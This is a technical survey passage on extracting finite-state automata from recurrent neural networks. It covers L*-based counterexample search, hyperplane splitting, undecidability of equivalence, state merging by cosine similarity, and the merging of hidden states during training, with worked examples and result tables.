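Angluin (1987) introduced the underlying algorithm, L\*, in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples*. It learns an unknown regular language exactly, using two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a given string belongs to the language. An equivalence query checks whether a candidate machine is correct and, if it isn't, returns a counterexample, which is a string that the machine classifies wrongly.

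L\* records the replies in a table. Each row stands for a prefix, each column for a suffix, and each entry shows whether the prefix followed by the suffix belongs to the language. If two prefixes have different rows, adding some suffix to both gives a string in the language for only one of them, so the prefixes must lead to different states. L\* therefore creates one state for each distinct row.

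Suppose the language contains the strings in which the number of 1s is a multiple of three. L\* then works as follows:

1. Start with the empty prefix and the empty suffix. The empty string has no 1s, so the entry is "yes".
2. Extend the prefix by each symbol. The string 0 also gives "yes", so it belongs to the same state. The string 1 gives "no", so it becomes a second state. Its own extensions, 10 and 11, both give "no" and add nothing new.
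3. Build the candidate machine. It has two states and accepts only strings without any 1s, because no symbol leads out of the "no" state.
4. Make an equivalence query. Suppose the reply is the counterexample 111.
5. Find the suffix that the candidate overlooked. The candidate treats 1 and 11 as the same state, but one more 1 gives 11 (no) and 111 (yes). The suffix 1 therefore becomes a new column.
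6. Fill in the new column. The prefix 11 now has a row of its own and becomes a third state. Its extensions, 110 and 111, match existing rows.

The finished table looks like this:

| Prefix | Followed by nothing | Followed by 1 | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no | A |
| 1 | no | no | B |
| 11 | no | yes | C |
| 0 | yes | no | A |
| 10 | no | no | B |
| 110 | no | yes | C |
| 111 | yes | no | A |

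The last four rows give the transitions that the first three don't. For example, a 1 leads from C back to A because the row for 111 equals the row for the empty prefix. The second equivalence query confirms this machine. Filling the table took membership queries for only 11 different strings.

No candidate can have more states than the minimal machine, since histories with different rows are never equivalent. Each counterexample adds at least one state. If the minimal machine has n states, L\* therefore proposes at most n − 1 wrong candidates. *L\* Search and Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata* (2016) gives the running time as polynomial in the size of the minimal machine and logarithmic in the length of the longest counterexample. All of this assumes that someone can answer equivalence queries correctly.

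### Letting a trained network answer

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) adapted L\* to trained networks in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. A membership query only requires running the network on a string to see whether it accepts. Equivalence queries are harder because the network and the candidate machine could differ on any of infinitely many strings. Finding a difference by trying random strings can take a long time if the two are similar.

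Weiss and colleagues instead compare the candidate with a second, rougher machine based on the network's hidden vectors. They build it much as Omlin and Giles did, with a breadth-first search in which one hidden vector represents each region. At first, however, the whole hidden space is a single region. During the search, they follow the same strings through the candidate and note which of its states each region corresponds to. Two kinds of conflict can occur:

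- The network and the candidate classify a string differently. The string is then a counterexample, and L\* uses it to correct the candidate.
- Two strings lead to the same region but to different states of the candidate. Since the candidate is minimal, there is a suffix after which those two states give different answers. Weiss and colleagues append this suffix to both strings and run them through the network. If the candidate is wrong about either one, that string is a counterexample. If it is right about both, the network treats the two histories differently, so their hidden vectors shouldn't share a region. The partition is then at fault, and the region has to be split.

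The method splits a region by training a support vector machine, a classifier that keeps its boundary as far as possible from the examples on both sides. The classifier separates the new vector from the others the search has found in the region. Each split adds one region, and the search starts again. When a search ends without a conflict, the method accepts the candidate.

The search can miss an error, as the example with multiples of three shows. Suppose a network has learned this language perfectly, and L\* proposes the two-state candidate from step 3. The empty string and the string 1 lead to the same region but to different states of the candidate. The network's answers match the candidate's for both strings, so the region splits into two. If the vector for 11 now falls into the same region as the vector for 1, the next search checks 0, 1, 10 and 11 and finds no conflict. It then accepts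 the wrong machine because it never tries 111.

Weiss and colleagues take two precautions against this. They start with one accepted and one rejected string as possible counterexamples. They also make the first split much more drastic than later ones, by cutting the space along the dimensions in which the conflicting vectors differ most. Their experiments used ten dimensions, which gives up to 1,024 regions. In the example, such a split would probably separate 11 from 1, and the search would go on to 111.

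L\* builds the final machine, and the partition only helps to find counterexamples. Any two states of the machine therefore differ on some string that the network has classified. Grid and clustering methods don't guarantee this, because a badly placed boundary can add states that match nothing in the network's behaviour.

### Machine sizes and extraction times

For each of the seven Tomita languages, Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU network with two layers and a hidden size of 100. The method returned the correct machine every time, in less than two seconds. They also trained GRU networks on random languages over three letters, each with a ten-state minimal machine, and limited each extraction to 30 seconds:

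| Hidden size | States in the three extracted machines | Extraction time | Mean fidelity on strings of length 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11, 11, 155 | All three reached the limit | 99.9% |
| 100 | 11, 10, 11 | 11 seconds on average | 99.9% |
| 500 | 10, 10, 10 | All three reached the limit | 99.9% |

When time runs out, the method returns its latest candidate, so a result can be accurate even though the comparison never finished. Over a wider set of 54 GRU and LSTM networks, Weiss and colleagues report that 36 extractions reached equivalence on exactly the language the network was meant to learn. By their own timings, however, 22 of the 54 extractions hit the time limit, so at least four of the 36 can't have completed the comparison.

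The fixed grid of Omlin and Giles, even with just two intervals per unit, produced no complete machine within 1,000 seconds for the networks trained on ten-state languages. The unfinished machines often had more than 60,000 states and covered almost no strings of length 1,000. They often agreed with the network on over 99% of the strings they did cover, but Weiss and colleagues suspect that this means little. The grid had 2^50 cells even for the smallest networks, so each hidden vector may have had a cell to itself.

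To compare their search with random sampling, they used a language for which random strings are nearly useless. It consists of strings of letters and round brackets in which the brackets balance. There are 28 symbols, so a random string of length six is ((())) only once in about 480 million draws. They trained a GRU and an LSTM network on balanced strings with up to 11 levels of nesting and on slightly altered versions of them. Both networks classified all their training strings correctly. Each method then had 400 seconds:

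| Network | Search for counterexamples | Fidelity on the training strings | Deepest nesting handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Partition | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | Random strings | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | Partition | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | Random strings | 94.19% | 3 |

For the GRU network, the random search found two counterexamples, the second after 32.6 seconds. The partition search found ten, none of which took more than 11 seconds. K-means clustering with up to 100 clusters produced machines that roughly handled three levels of nesting but also accepted some unbalanced strings.

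### Errors behind perfect test scores

One of those ten counterexamples was an unbalanced string that the GRU network wrongly accepted. Weiss and colleagues found many such errors in networks that had made no mistakes in training or testing, and call these cases "annoyingly frequent". Three further networks each scored 100% on at least 20,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings:

| Task | String wrongly accepted | States in the last machine |
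|---|---|---|
| Recognise simple email addresses | 25.net | 134 |
| Recognise strings with the digits 1 to 5 in order, mixed with letters | aca11 | 118 |
| Recognise lists in square brackets, without nesting | [[,] | 441 |

The string 25.net isn't an email address because it has no @ sign. The partition search found it in 1.6 seconds, while 400 seconds of random sampling found no errors. K-means clustering returned a machine that rejected every string.

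The network for ordered digits shows most clearly what the search adds. Its language requires all five digits in order, each of which may repeat before the next one appears, and its minimal machine has seven states. L\* proposed this machine after 9.5 seconds. The network and the machine agreed on all 2,000 test strings, so a researcher with only the test set would have had no reason to reject it. After another 85 seconds, the search found that the network accepts aca11, whose only digit is 1.

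From then on, a machine faithful to the network had to differ from the correct machine for the task, because the network made errors. A single error can make the faithful machine much larger. Suppose a network accepts every string with an even number of 1s, except that it wrongly rejects 1111. Two states are enough for the task, but a machine that describes the network must also recognise when the whole string so far is empty, 1, 11, 111 or 1111, which takes five more states. The resulting seven-state machine describes this network accurately, although it looks worse than the two-state parity machine.

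After 400 seconds, the machine for the ordered-digits network had 118 states. It agreed with the network on all the training strings and on more than 99.9% of random strings at every length tested. L\* creates a state only when the network's answers require it, so the network must distinguish at least 118 classes of histories, while the task requires only seven. This is evidence that the network learned something more complicated than the rule. It is hard to tell what it learned from the machine, because a diagram with 118 states over 31 symbols is hardly easier to read than the weights.

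The extracted machines did not always stay faithful to their networks as they grew. The 134-state machine for the email network did little better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small machine could represent what that network had learned. They also found that long counterexamples often made the machine much larger without making it more accurate on other strings, so their method always returns the shortest counterexample available.

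### Stopping too early and never stopping

The method never returns a false counterexample, because it checks each one against the network. But it can miss real ones, because the candidate and the rough machine may agree with each other and both differ from the network, as in the example with multiples of three. This happened in one of the 54 extractions, where the search accepted a two-state machine for an LSTM network trained on a five-state language. The three machines in that group had an average fidelity of 93% on strings of length ten. If the other two were perfect, the two-state machine agreed with its network on only 79% of these strings.

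The opposite problem arises when a network's behaviour has infinitely many classes of equivalent histories. Every candidate is then wrong, and a perfect search would refute each one. In the experiment with brackets, the candidates accepted balanced strings up to some depth, and each counterexample typically raised that depth by one. Weiss and colleagues say that for some networks the process can take a long time and yield more than 30,000 states. A time limit ends the process, but one can't tell from the last candidate whether the next would have been final or the sequence would have continued forever.

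Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud simplified the search in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*. When two hidden vectors h₁ and h₂ conflict, they split the region with the flat boundary halfway between them, which contains all points x for which

(h₂ − h₁) · (x − (h₁ + h₂)/2) = 0.

The method needs no training. The tests used LSTM and GRU networks with 16 units, trained on the seven Tomita languages and 20 other regular languages, and each extraction run had a limit of ten seconds. The extracted machine had a fidelity of 1.00 for 25 of the 27 LSTM networks and 23 of the 27 GRU networks. Extraction was significantly faster than with support vector machines, although many runs used the full ten seconds with either method. Starting from k-means clusters instead of a single region reduced the number of splits but saved no time overall.

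Several of these networks had not learned their language, so they show the difference between fidelity and accuracy. The LSTM network for Tomita's language 5, strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, classified only 83% of strings correctly. Its other scores imply that it accepted essentially every string in the language and about as many outside it. The extracted machine reproduced the network's answers with a fidelity of 1.00, so it also classified 83% of strings correctly. It had four states, the same number as the correct machine, so the problem could not be detected from its size.

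The worst result came from a language in which the fifth symbol from the end must be 1. A machine for this language has to store the last five symbols, which takes 32 states. The LSTM network was 99% accurate, but the extraction ran out of time with a 28-state machine whose fidelity was 0.68.

Wickramasinghe and colleagues also stop the search after ten splits without a counterexample, or once the strings are more than five symbols longer than the last counterexample. They argue that further disagreements are then unlikely. That may be true of their small networks, but in the ordered-digits network of Weiss and colleagues, the decisive counterexample appeared only after 85 seconds. Wickramasinghe and colleagues used test strings no longer than the training strings, so their scores don't cover longer ones.

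A finite test can prove that an extracted machine is equivalent to the network if there is a known limit on how many states each has. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, cites a result that if two machines with k states differ at all, they differ on some string of at most 2k − 1 symbols. Perfect agreement on all binary strings of up to 15 symbols, the longest in Wickramasinghe and colleagues' tests, would therefore prove equivalence if both the machine and the network had at most eight states. But nobody knows in advance how many states a network's behaviour requires, or whether the number is finite.

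### What no algorithm can decide

Weiss and colleagues said that an exact equivalence test was "likely to be intractable", but did not prove it. Marzouk and de la Higuera proved results about such tests for a related type of network, the language model, which gives each string a numerical weight instead of accepting or rejecting it. Weiss and colleagues later extended their L\* extraction method to probabilistic machines, which assign a probability to each string, according to Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud (2025).

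In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) consider two classes of networks. Networks in the first class have a single hidden layer of rectified linear units, and the weights they assign to strings need not form a probability distribution. Networks in the second class may use any computable activation function but must be consistent, meaning that the weights of all strings are probabilities that add up to 1.

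| Class of networks | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rectified linear units, one hidden layer | Decide whether the network and a weighted or probabilistic machine give every string the same weight | Undecidable |
| Rectified linear units, one hidden layer | Compute any distance between the network and such a machine | No algorithm exists |
| Rectified linear units, one hidden layer | Decide whether they agree on all strings up to a given length | EXP-hard |
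| Consistent, any computable activation function | Decide whether some string's probability differs by more than a given amount c | Decidable |
| Consistent, any computable activation function | Decide the same for strings up to a given length | NP-hard |

"Undecidable" means no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. An EXP-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. For NP-hard problems, no known algorithm takes less than exponential time in the worst case.

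The first result depends on a network's ability to simulate any computer program. Marzouk and de la Higuera construct a network that simulates a given program while assigning weights to strings of the letter a. While the program runs, the weights match those of a one-state machine that gives a string of n letters the weight 1/2^(n+1). If the program halts, the weights change. A general equivalence test could therefore determine whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible. The result about distances follows because a distance of zero would mean that the network and the machine are equivalent.

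If the network and the machine are both consistent, an algorithm can decide whether their probabilities for any string differ by more than c. It lists all strings in order and compares the two probabilities of each. Because the probabilities of all strings sum to 1, the listed strings eventually account for at least 1 − c of the total under both the network and the machine. No remaining string can then have a probability above c under either, so the algorithm can stop. For the one-state machine just described and c = 0.001, the first ten strings are enough. For a language model with a large vocabulary, the list could be far too long to complete.

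These theorems don't cover the networks from which Weiss and colleagues extracted machines. Those networks accept or reject strings and use GRU and LSTM units. Wickramasinghe and colleagues cite the theorems as showing that equivalence is undecidable in general, but Marzouk and de la Higuera explicitly leave open the case of tanh and sigmoid units. They also leave open whether an algorithm can compare an ordinary finite-state machine with the set of strings that a language model weights above some threshold. Using a threshold this way is the closest analogue to accepting and rejecting.

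The undecidability proof also depends on hidden activities having unlimited precision. A network on a real computer has finitely many possible hidden vectors, so an exact comparison is possible in principle. But 50 units with 32 bits each allow up to 2^1600 vectors, far too many to check. Marzouk and de la Higuera argue that their NP-hardness result also holds at finite precision and for LSTM and GRU networks, so it is more relevant in practice.

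### How training affects the evaluation

In his thesis, Marzouk discusses a further difficulty in comparing extraction methods. Researchers first train a network on a known language and then extract a machine from the network. If the machine doesn't match the language, the error may come from either step. The training strings, initial weights, training algorithm and loss function all influence what the network learns. Marzouk concludes that any such evaluation is "intrinsically biased by the RNN training phase".

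He also argues that no choice of network removes this dependence. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient procedure can learn every regular language from examples if the examples may come from any distribution. Any network must therefore fail to learn some languages from some sets of training strings, whatever extraction method is used afterwards.

Marzouk compared extraction methods on the Tomita languages, training each type of network five times to reduce the effect of chance. The method of Weiss and colleagues was faster than k-means and the fixed grid, recovered the correct machine more often, and generalised better. However, his experiment included networks with test accuracies as low as 85%, and the correct machine for a language doesn't accurately describe a network that makes that many errors. How often a method recovers the correct machine is a fair test of extraction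 only if the networks have learned the language, and Weiss and colleagues' counterexamples show that a network can get a perfect test score without having learned it.

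## Merging equivalent states after training and during it

A search for counterexamples has to run the network on new strings chosen during the search. Merrill and Tsilivis instead use a fixed sample of strings. They start with a machine that only memorises the network's outputs on that sample, then merge its states until it also produces outputs for other strings. Van Rossem and Saxe extracted a machine at every epoch and found that states can merge in a similar way inside a network while it trains.

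### From a tree to a machine

Merrill and Tsilivis's algorithm has five steps:

1. Run the network on the sample. After every prefix of every string, record the hidden vector and whether the network accepts.
2. Build a tree with one state for each distinct prefix, and label each state with the network's answer.
3. Compare the states in pairs. Merge two states if they have the same label and the cosine of their hidden vectors is greater than 1 − κ, where κ is a small number that the researcher chooses. (The cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors.)
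4. To merge two states, delete one and give its transitions to the other, which keeps its own hidden vector.
5. When no pair passes the test, minimise the machine.

The merging in steps 3 and 4 lets the machine handle new strings, because it creates loops, which let the machine process strings of any length. Minimising the tree directly would give a smaller machine that still rejects every string outside the sample, since minimisation never changes which strings a machine accepts.

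The one-unit parity network, with the update h′ = tanh(3h(1 − 2x)) and the start value 0.5, needs only the four strings of length two. Their tree has seven states. The empty prefix and the prefixes 0, 00 and 11 lead to positive values of h, and 1, 01 and 10 lead to negative ones. The cosine of two single numbers is 1 if they have the same sign and −1 if they don't, so the seven states merge into two. The transitions inherited from the tree are exactly those of the parity machine.

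This example also shows a limit of the cosine, which ignores the length of a vector. If a network stored part of its memory in the length of its hidden vector, the test in step 3 could merge states that the network distinguishes.

Merrill and Tsilivis say that comparing labels guarantees that the machine gives the same answers as the network on the sample, but the test compares only the current labels. In a network that decides whether the number of 1s is a multiple of three, the histories 1 and 11 have the same label but are not equivalent. If their hidden vectors passed the cosine test, the merged state would have two different successors on the symbol 1. They note that merging can produce a non-deterministic machine and that an equivalent deterministic one always exists. But the deterministic machine may not agree with the network, so the choice of κ matters a great deal.

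### Saturation and the threshold

The algorithm's justification comes from saturated networks, in which every unit is at 1 or −1. If two saturated vectors of 100 units differ in only one unit, the 99 matching units each contribute 1 to the dot product and the other contributes −1, so the cosine is (99 − 1)/100 = 0.98. Vectors that differ in more units have a lower cosine, and identical vectors have a cosine of 1. Merrill and Tsilivis used networks with 100 units and set κ to 0.01, which gives a threshold of 0.99. This is halfway between 0.98 and 1, so it keeps any two different saturated vectors apart.

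With d units, the closest pair of different saturated vectors has a cosine similarity of 1 − 2/d, so the threshold κ must become stricter as the network grows. For 1,000 units, κ must be below 0.002.

Trained networks are only approximately saturated. To allow for this, Merrill and Tsilivis scale all vectors to length 1 and assume that each hidden vector lies within a distance ε of its saturated version. They prove that two vectors with a cosine of at least 1 − κ have the same saturated version if

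√κ < √2 (1/√d − ε).

The proof adds three distances. If the cosine of two hidden vectors is at least 1 − κ, they are at most √(2κ) apart. Each lies within ε of its saturated version, so the saturated versions are at most √(2κ) + 2ε apart. Two different saturated vectors of length 1 are at least 2/√d apart, so the saturated versions must be the same if √(2κ) + 2ε < 2/√d.

For 100 units and κ = 0.01, the condition requires ε to be below about 0.029. This is strict, because a single unit at 0.7 violates it even if the other 99 are at 1 or −1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Merrill and Tsilivis did not measure ε in their experiments. They found that a very small κ followed by minimisation worked without checking the condition.

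A study of 1,350 networks by Muškardin and colleagues provides some indirect evidence that saturation helps. Clusters mixed different states most in simple recurrent networks with rectified linear units, whose activities have no upper limit. Even logistic regression, which was given the correct states, separated them less well in these networks. Muškardin and colleagues suggest that tanh networks may do better because their vectors gather where tanh is saturated, but they did not test this explanation.

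### Results on the Tomita languages

Merrill and Tsilivis trained simple tanh networks on the seven Tomita languages. For each language, they used 100,000 strings of 100 symbols, with the correct answer given after every prefix. Before extraction, they checked that the networks were 100% accurate on longer strings. They then built each tree from 300 strings of length ten and tested the final machine on 1,000 strings of up to 50 symbols. For comparison, they extracted machines using k-means with 20 clusters. The state counts leave out the state from which no continuation can lead to acceptance, so some are one lower than in the earlier table of these languages.

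| Language | States in the correct machine | Accuracy after state merging | Accuracy with k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 4 | 99.62% | 57.35% |

Each figure is the mean of five runs. For language 7, state merging found exactly the right machine in three of the five. The runs differed in the strings sampled for the tree, so they show how much the result depends on the sample, but not how much it would vary between networks.

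The two methods differ only on language 7, where k-means did little better than chance. Wang and colleagues had extracted correct machines for this language with k-means, so the failure may be due to the details of this comparison rather than to clustering in general.

A sample of about 25 strings was enough to recover the correct machine for language 5. For language 7, the correct machine first appeared with 135 strings, but even 500 did not always produce it.

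A fixed sample is convenient when a researcher has only recordings of a network, but the method can't search for new strings on which the extracted machine and the network disagree, as the L\* methods do. If one of these networks had wrongly accepted a few unusual strings, as some of Weiss and colleagues' networks did, a random sample would probably have missed those strings.

### Training past perfect accuracy

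The networks reached 100% accuracy on the development strings, a separate set used to monitor training, within one or two epochs. Merrill and Tsilivis kept training them for about 20 more, and the machines became easier to extract. For language 6, the same network was fully accurate after both 2 and 20 epochs, but extracting the correct machine took far fewer strings after 20.

For languages 1 to 6, the number of states left after merging but before minimisation also tended to fall with further training, apart from some sudden increases. Merrill and Tsilivis call this implicit merging and suggest that training itself pushes vectors for the same state together. One possible cause is weight growth, which brings a tanh network closer to saturation. Merrill and Tsilivis confirmed that their networks' weights grew but did not test whether this caused the merging.

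The parity network shows how growing weights could have this effect. Suppose training raises the weight in its update from 1.5 to 3 and then to 6. Its answers are correct throughout. For a single unit the cosine depends only on signs, so let us instead merge two values if they have the same label and lie within 0.01 of each other:

| Weight | States for all strings of up to ten symbols | String length at which no new states appear |
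|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 11 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 |

A larger weight brings the hidden values close to ±1 in fewer steps, so the last states of the tree merge with earlier ones sooner. The extraction then needs shorter strings and finds fewer states, but all three networks compute parity and their machines minimise to the same two states. Extraction can therefore become easier after long training without any change in what the network computes.

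### Inputs that are numbers

Merrill and Tsilivis's tree requires a finite alphabet, because each state has a branch for each symbol. Many networks instead receive measurements, such as temperatures, which can take infinitely many values. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extends the method to such inputs. In the tested version, each transition carries an interval of numbers, or a box if the input has several dimensions.

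The researcher first divides the possible inputs into a finite number of classes, for example negative numbers and all others. Each state of the tree has at most one transition per class to another state. If four sequences begin with 1.4, 3.39, 1.9 and 2.3, they share one transition, labelled with the interval from 1.4 to 3.39. Each state stores the smallest box that contains the hidden vectors recorded for it. The algorithm merges two states if they have the same label and the cosine similarity between the centres of their boxes is close to 1. It then widens the intervals on their transitions where necessary.

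A transition applies only to numbers inside its interval, so the tree in this example would reject any sequence that begins with 5, even one the network accepts, until merging or more data widened the interval.

To test the method, Slimi and colleagues adapted the Tomita languages to sequences of numbers between −10 and 10. In language 4, for instance, three consecutive negative numbers must never occur. The results in the workshop proceedings of December 2025 were modest, but Slimi and colleagues later found errors in their code for merging, minimisation and network training. They state that the results of the corrected version replace the earlier ones:

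| Language | States, workshop version | Fidelity, workshop version | States, corrected version | Fidelity, corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 82.33% | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 7 | 62.75% | 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 16 | 99.14% | 4 | 100% |
| 4 | 43 | 86.86% | 3 | 100% |
| 5 | 11 | 88.07% | 4 | 100% |
| 6 | 9 | 82.75% | 3 | 100% |
| 7 | 40 | 71.53% | 4 | 100% |

In the workshop version, Slimi and colleagues had blamed most of the disagreement on too small a sample of sequences. This was plausible because the machines mostly erred by rejecting sequences that the networks accepted. The correction shows that low fidelity can come from the extraction code as well as from the network or the data.

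The corrected scores are perfect, but the task is easier than its infinite alphabet makes it seem. The published example divides the inputs at 0, which is also where the language divides them, so each number counts only as negative or non-negative and the problem is close to the original one with two symbols. For a network trained on real measurements, nobody may know where to divide the inputs. Slimi and colleagues can detect a division that is too coarse, because two sequences from the same classes then receive different answers, and they suggest trying a finer one. They have not yet tested the method on real measurements.

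### Extracting a machine at every epoch

Merrill and Tsilivis saw merging in networks that already solved their task, while Van Rossem and Saxe tracked a network throughout training. Their network had 100 rectified linear units and small initial weights, and learned parity from all strings of up to ten symbols, without regularisation. At every epoch, they created a state for each training string, treated states as the same if their hidden vectors were almost equal, and followed the network's updates to find the transitions.

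At the start, the machine had few states and its outputs were random. As the network learned, the machine grew into a complete tree with a separate state for each training string, which meant the network had memorised its data. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge, until every transition led to an existing state and the machine was finite. The error on strings longer than any in the training data then fell suddenly, at the same time for every length tested. The trained network was still correct on strings of 10,000 symbols.

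Training does not reward correct outputs on strings longer than those in the training data, so the merging needs an explanation. Van Rossem and Saxe attribute it to how gradient descent affects two nearby hidden vectors.

### Why two hidden vectors merge

Their model considers two histories whose hidden vectors are a small distance r apart, and N continuations that occur in the training data after both. It leaves out the rest of the network and treats everything that happens after the two vectors as a set of smooth functions, one for each continuation. The argument can be put in five steps:

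1. Because r is small, each function is nearly a straight line between the two vectors. If the line for a continuation has slope s, the network's outputs for the two histories differ by s × r after that continuation.
2. Suppose the correct outputs are the same for both histories after every continuation. Training then has to bring every difference s × r to zero. It can do this by reducing the distance or by reducing the slopes, and gradient descent does both at once.
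3. The two changes happen at linked speeds. Every continuation pulls the same two hidden vectors together, but each slope learns only from its own continuation. If S is the mean of the squared slopes, the gradients imply that r² − cS stays constant throughout training. The number c is N times the learning speed of the hidden vectors divided by that of the slopes.
4. Training stops when either r or S reaches zero. If the constant is positive, r² can't fall below it, so the slopes vanish and the vectors stay apart.
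5. If the constant is negative, S can't reach zero, so r has to. The two vectors merge.

Two histories with the same correct outputs therefore merge if r² is smaller than cS at the start. Merging requires enough data because c grows with the number of continuations. For example, suppose r² starts at 0.01, S starts at 0.04, and the hidden vectors learn at a tenth of the speed of the slopes. With one continuation, c is 0.1 and the constant r² − cS is 0.01 − 0.004 = 0.006, so the vectors move slightly closer and stop when r² reaches 0.006. With ten continuations, c is 1 and the constant is −0.03, so the vectors merge.

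The hidden vectors of two histories can't merge if the correct outputs differ after even one continuation, because a single vector can't produce two different outputs after the same continuation. So histories can merge only if they are equivalent, or look equivalent because the training data contains only some of the possible continuations.

The initial weights matter because they determine r and S at the start. With small weights, each update multiplies distances by a factor G that is less than 1 on average. The vectors for long histories therefore start closer together than those for short ones. The slopes shrink in the same way with the length of the continuation, so the shortest continuations matter most. Van Rossem and Saxe arrive at the rough condition

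C < N × G^(n − m),

where m is the length of the shorter history, n is the length of the shortest continuation, and C is an unknown constant that depends on the network. In their data n is 0, because the training set includes the correct output for each history itself. If G = 0.1, the factor G^(−m) is 100 for histories of two symbols and 100 million for histories of eight. If G = 0.9, it is only 1.2 and 2.3. Longer histories have fewer continuations in the data (7 after eight symbols, compared with 511 after two), but with small weights this disadvantage is minor.

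Since C is unknown, the condition predicts the direction of each effect but not the exact point at which merging begins. Van Rossem and Saxe tested these predictions by training networks with many combinations of data size and initial weights. The networks with enough data and small enough initial weights had far fewer states, and their accuracy on strings of 100 symbols rose from chance to 100% across a sharp boundary. This is stronger evidence than watching one network train, because the researchers changed the proposed causes and the result changed as predicted.

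Muškardin and colleagues found another sign that initial weights affect how a network arranges its states. They built networks by hand to implement known machines, added noise to the weights, and trained the networks until they were accurate again. With six clusters per state, k-means separated the states perfectly in 90 of these 95 networks, compared with 629 of the 1,350 trained from random weights. The comparison is not exact, because the larger group included several types of network and some that were only 80% accurate.

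### Why the tree comes first

This form of the model predicts that the distance between the hidden vectors of two equivalent histories shrinks from the start, but the extracted machine first grew into a tree. To explain the growth, van Rossem and Saxe used a second version, in which the two vectors can drift at different speeds. One vector may then move ahead of the other, so the distance increases before it shrinks to zero.

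They expected a hidden vector's learning speed to be proportional to the length of its history, since a longer history passes through the same weights more often. Pairs of histories with very different lengths should therefore move apart at first more often than pairs with similar lengths, and they observed this. They also found that pairs of equivalent histories that first moved apart and then merged could account for all of the later fall in the number of states.

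The model assumes that a network can move each hidden vector and each slope independently, although all of them depend on the same weights. It also includes only the interaction between two nearby vectors. The straight-line approximation seems reasonable, since in a sample of 100 pairs its error averaged less than a tenth of the main term for the pairs that merged.

### Merged pairs and redundant states

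By the end of training, 103,460 pairs of hidden vectors had merged, and in every pair the two histories agreed on all future outputs. The model predicts this, but the result would be hard to avoid in any network that fits its training data. In the parity task, two histories that require the same current output also require the same outputs after every continuation. A network can't give different outputs from almost identical vectors, so one with almost no training error can't merge an even history with an odd one. The model's prediction about which equivalent histories merge is more informative.

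The training strings form about a million pairs with equal parity, and most of them did not merge. If the count of mergers covers all of these pairs, only about a tenth merged. As the condition predicts, pairs that included a short history did not merge, and mergers began only above a certain length. Even above that length, some equivalent pairs never merged. Van Rossem and Saxe suggest that these pairs' hidden vectors never came close enough to interact.

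The machine can be finite despite these redundant states, because merging only has to make every transition lead to an existing state. Minimisation then reduced it to the two-state parity machine.

Van Rossem and Saxe also claim that a finite machine must be correct on strings of every length if the training data includes all strings up to the number of states in the task's minimal machine. In general, longer strings are necessary. For example, the minimal machine that checks whether the number of 1s is a multiple of three has three states. If the training strings have at most three symbols, the data contains no continuation of 011, so a network could merge 011 with 1, since both require the answer "no". It would then treat 0111 like 11 and answer "no", although 0111 contains three 1s. Their own experiment used strings of ten symbols for a task that needs two states, far longer than their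 claim requires.

### Other tasks and architectures

Van Rossem and Saxe repeated their experiments on tasks defined by random machines with up to seven states and reported similar results. A network with tanh units instead of rectified linear units behaved similarly, which suggests that merging does not depend on saturation. The theory assumes smooth functions, but adding a sudden jump to the output function only made the results noisier.

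They also examined a transformer, which relates the positions of a sequence through weights called attention and passes no hidden vector from one symbol to the next. The transformer had one layer and learned subtraction modulo 96. Its hidden activities showed no clear merging during training, but the number of distinct attention patterns rose and then fell, much like the number of states in the recurrent network. It is unclear what this means for the transformer's computation. A transformer has no update that repeats for every symbol, so merged activities don't form transitions back to earlier states, and the argument from merging to a finite machine no longer applies.

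### How close counts as equal

Both extraction methods need a tolerance for deciding when two hidden vectors are the same. Merrill and Tsilivis use an angle, and van Rossem and Saxe use a distance, equal to 1% of the standard deviation of the hidden vectors. The parity network, with its original weight of 3, shows what this choice does. The table gives the states for all strings of up to ten symbols, if we ignore the labels and merge any values closer together than the tolerance:

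| Tolerance | States | After minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | No complete machine, because the last states have no transitions |
| 0.001 | 7 | Parity machine |
| 0.01 | 5 | Parity machine |
| 0.1 | 3 | Parity machine |
| 0.5 | 2 | Parity machine |
| 1.5 | 1 | No valid machine, because one state has both outputs |

The number of states before minimisation depends heavily on the tolerance, but the minimal machine stays the same over a wide range of tolerances. Merrill and Tsilivis saw the same pattern in their network for language 2, which accepts repetitions of 10. With a tolerance of κ = 0.01, merging left many redundant states, and minimisation reduced them to the correct machine. With κ = 0.4, merging alone gave a nearly minimal machine. With κ = 0.5, the result was a two-state machine that accepted only the empty string. Too strict a tolerance leaves extra states and requires more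 data, while too loose a tolerance merges distinct states, which minimisation can't separate again.

The growth and merging that van Rossem and Saxe observed also depend on the tolerance. At the start of training, the small weights place many hidden vectors so close together that they count as one state. Part of the growth into a tree is therefore just these vectors moving further apart than the tolerance. Van Rossem and Saxe showed that the average distance between hidden vectors never decreased, which rules out a shrinking of the whole hidden space as the cause of the later mergers. This check assumes that the tolerance was fixed, as they say it was. If it had grown with the spread of the vectors, some pairs could have merged without moving closer together.

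The transformer results were much more sensitive to the choice of tolerance. Van Rossem and Saxe set it to 1.25 times the largest distance at the start of training. With a considerably larger or smaller value, they counted either one state or the maximum number at every epoch. The rise and fall in attention patterns is therefore weaker evidence than the merging in the recurrent network.

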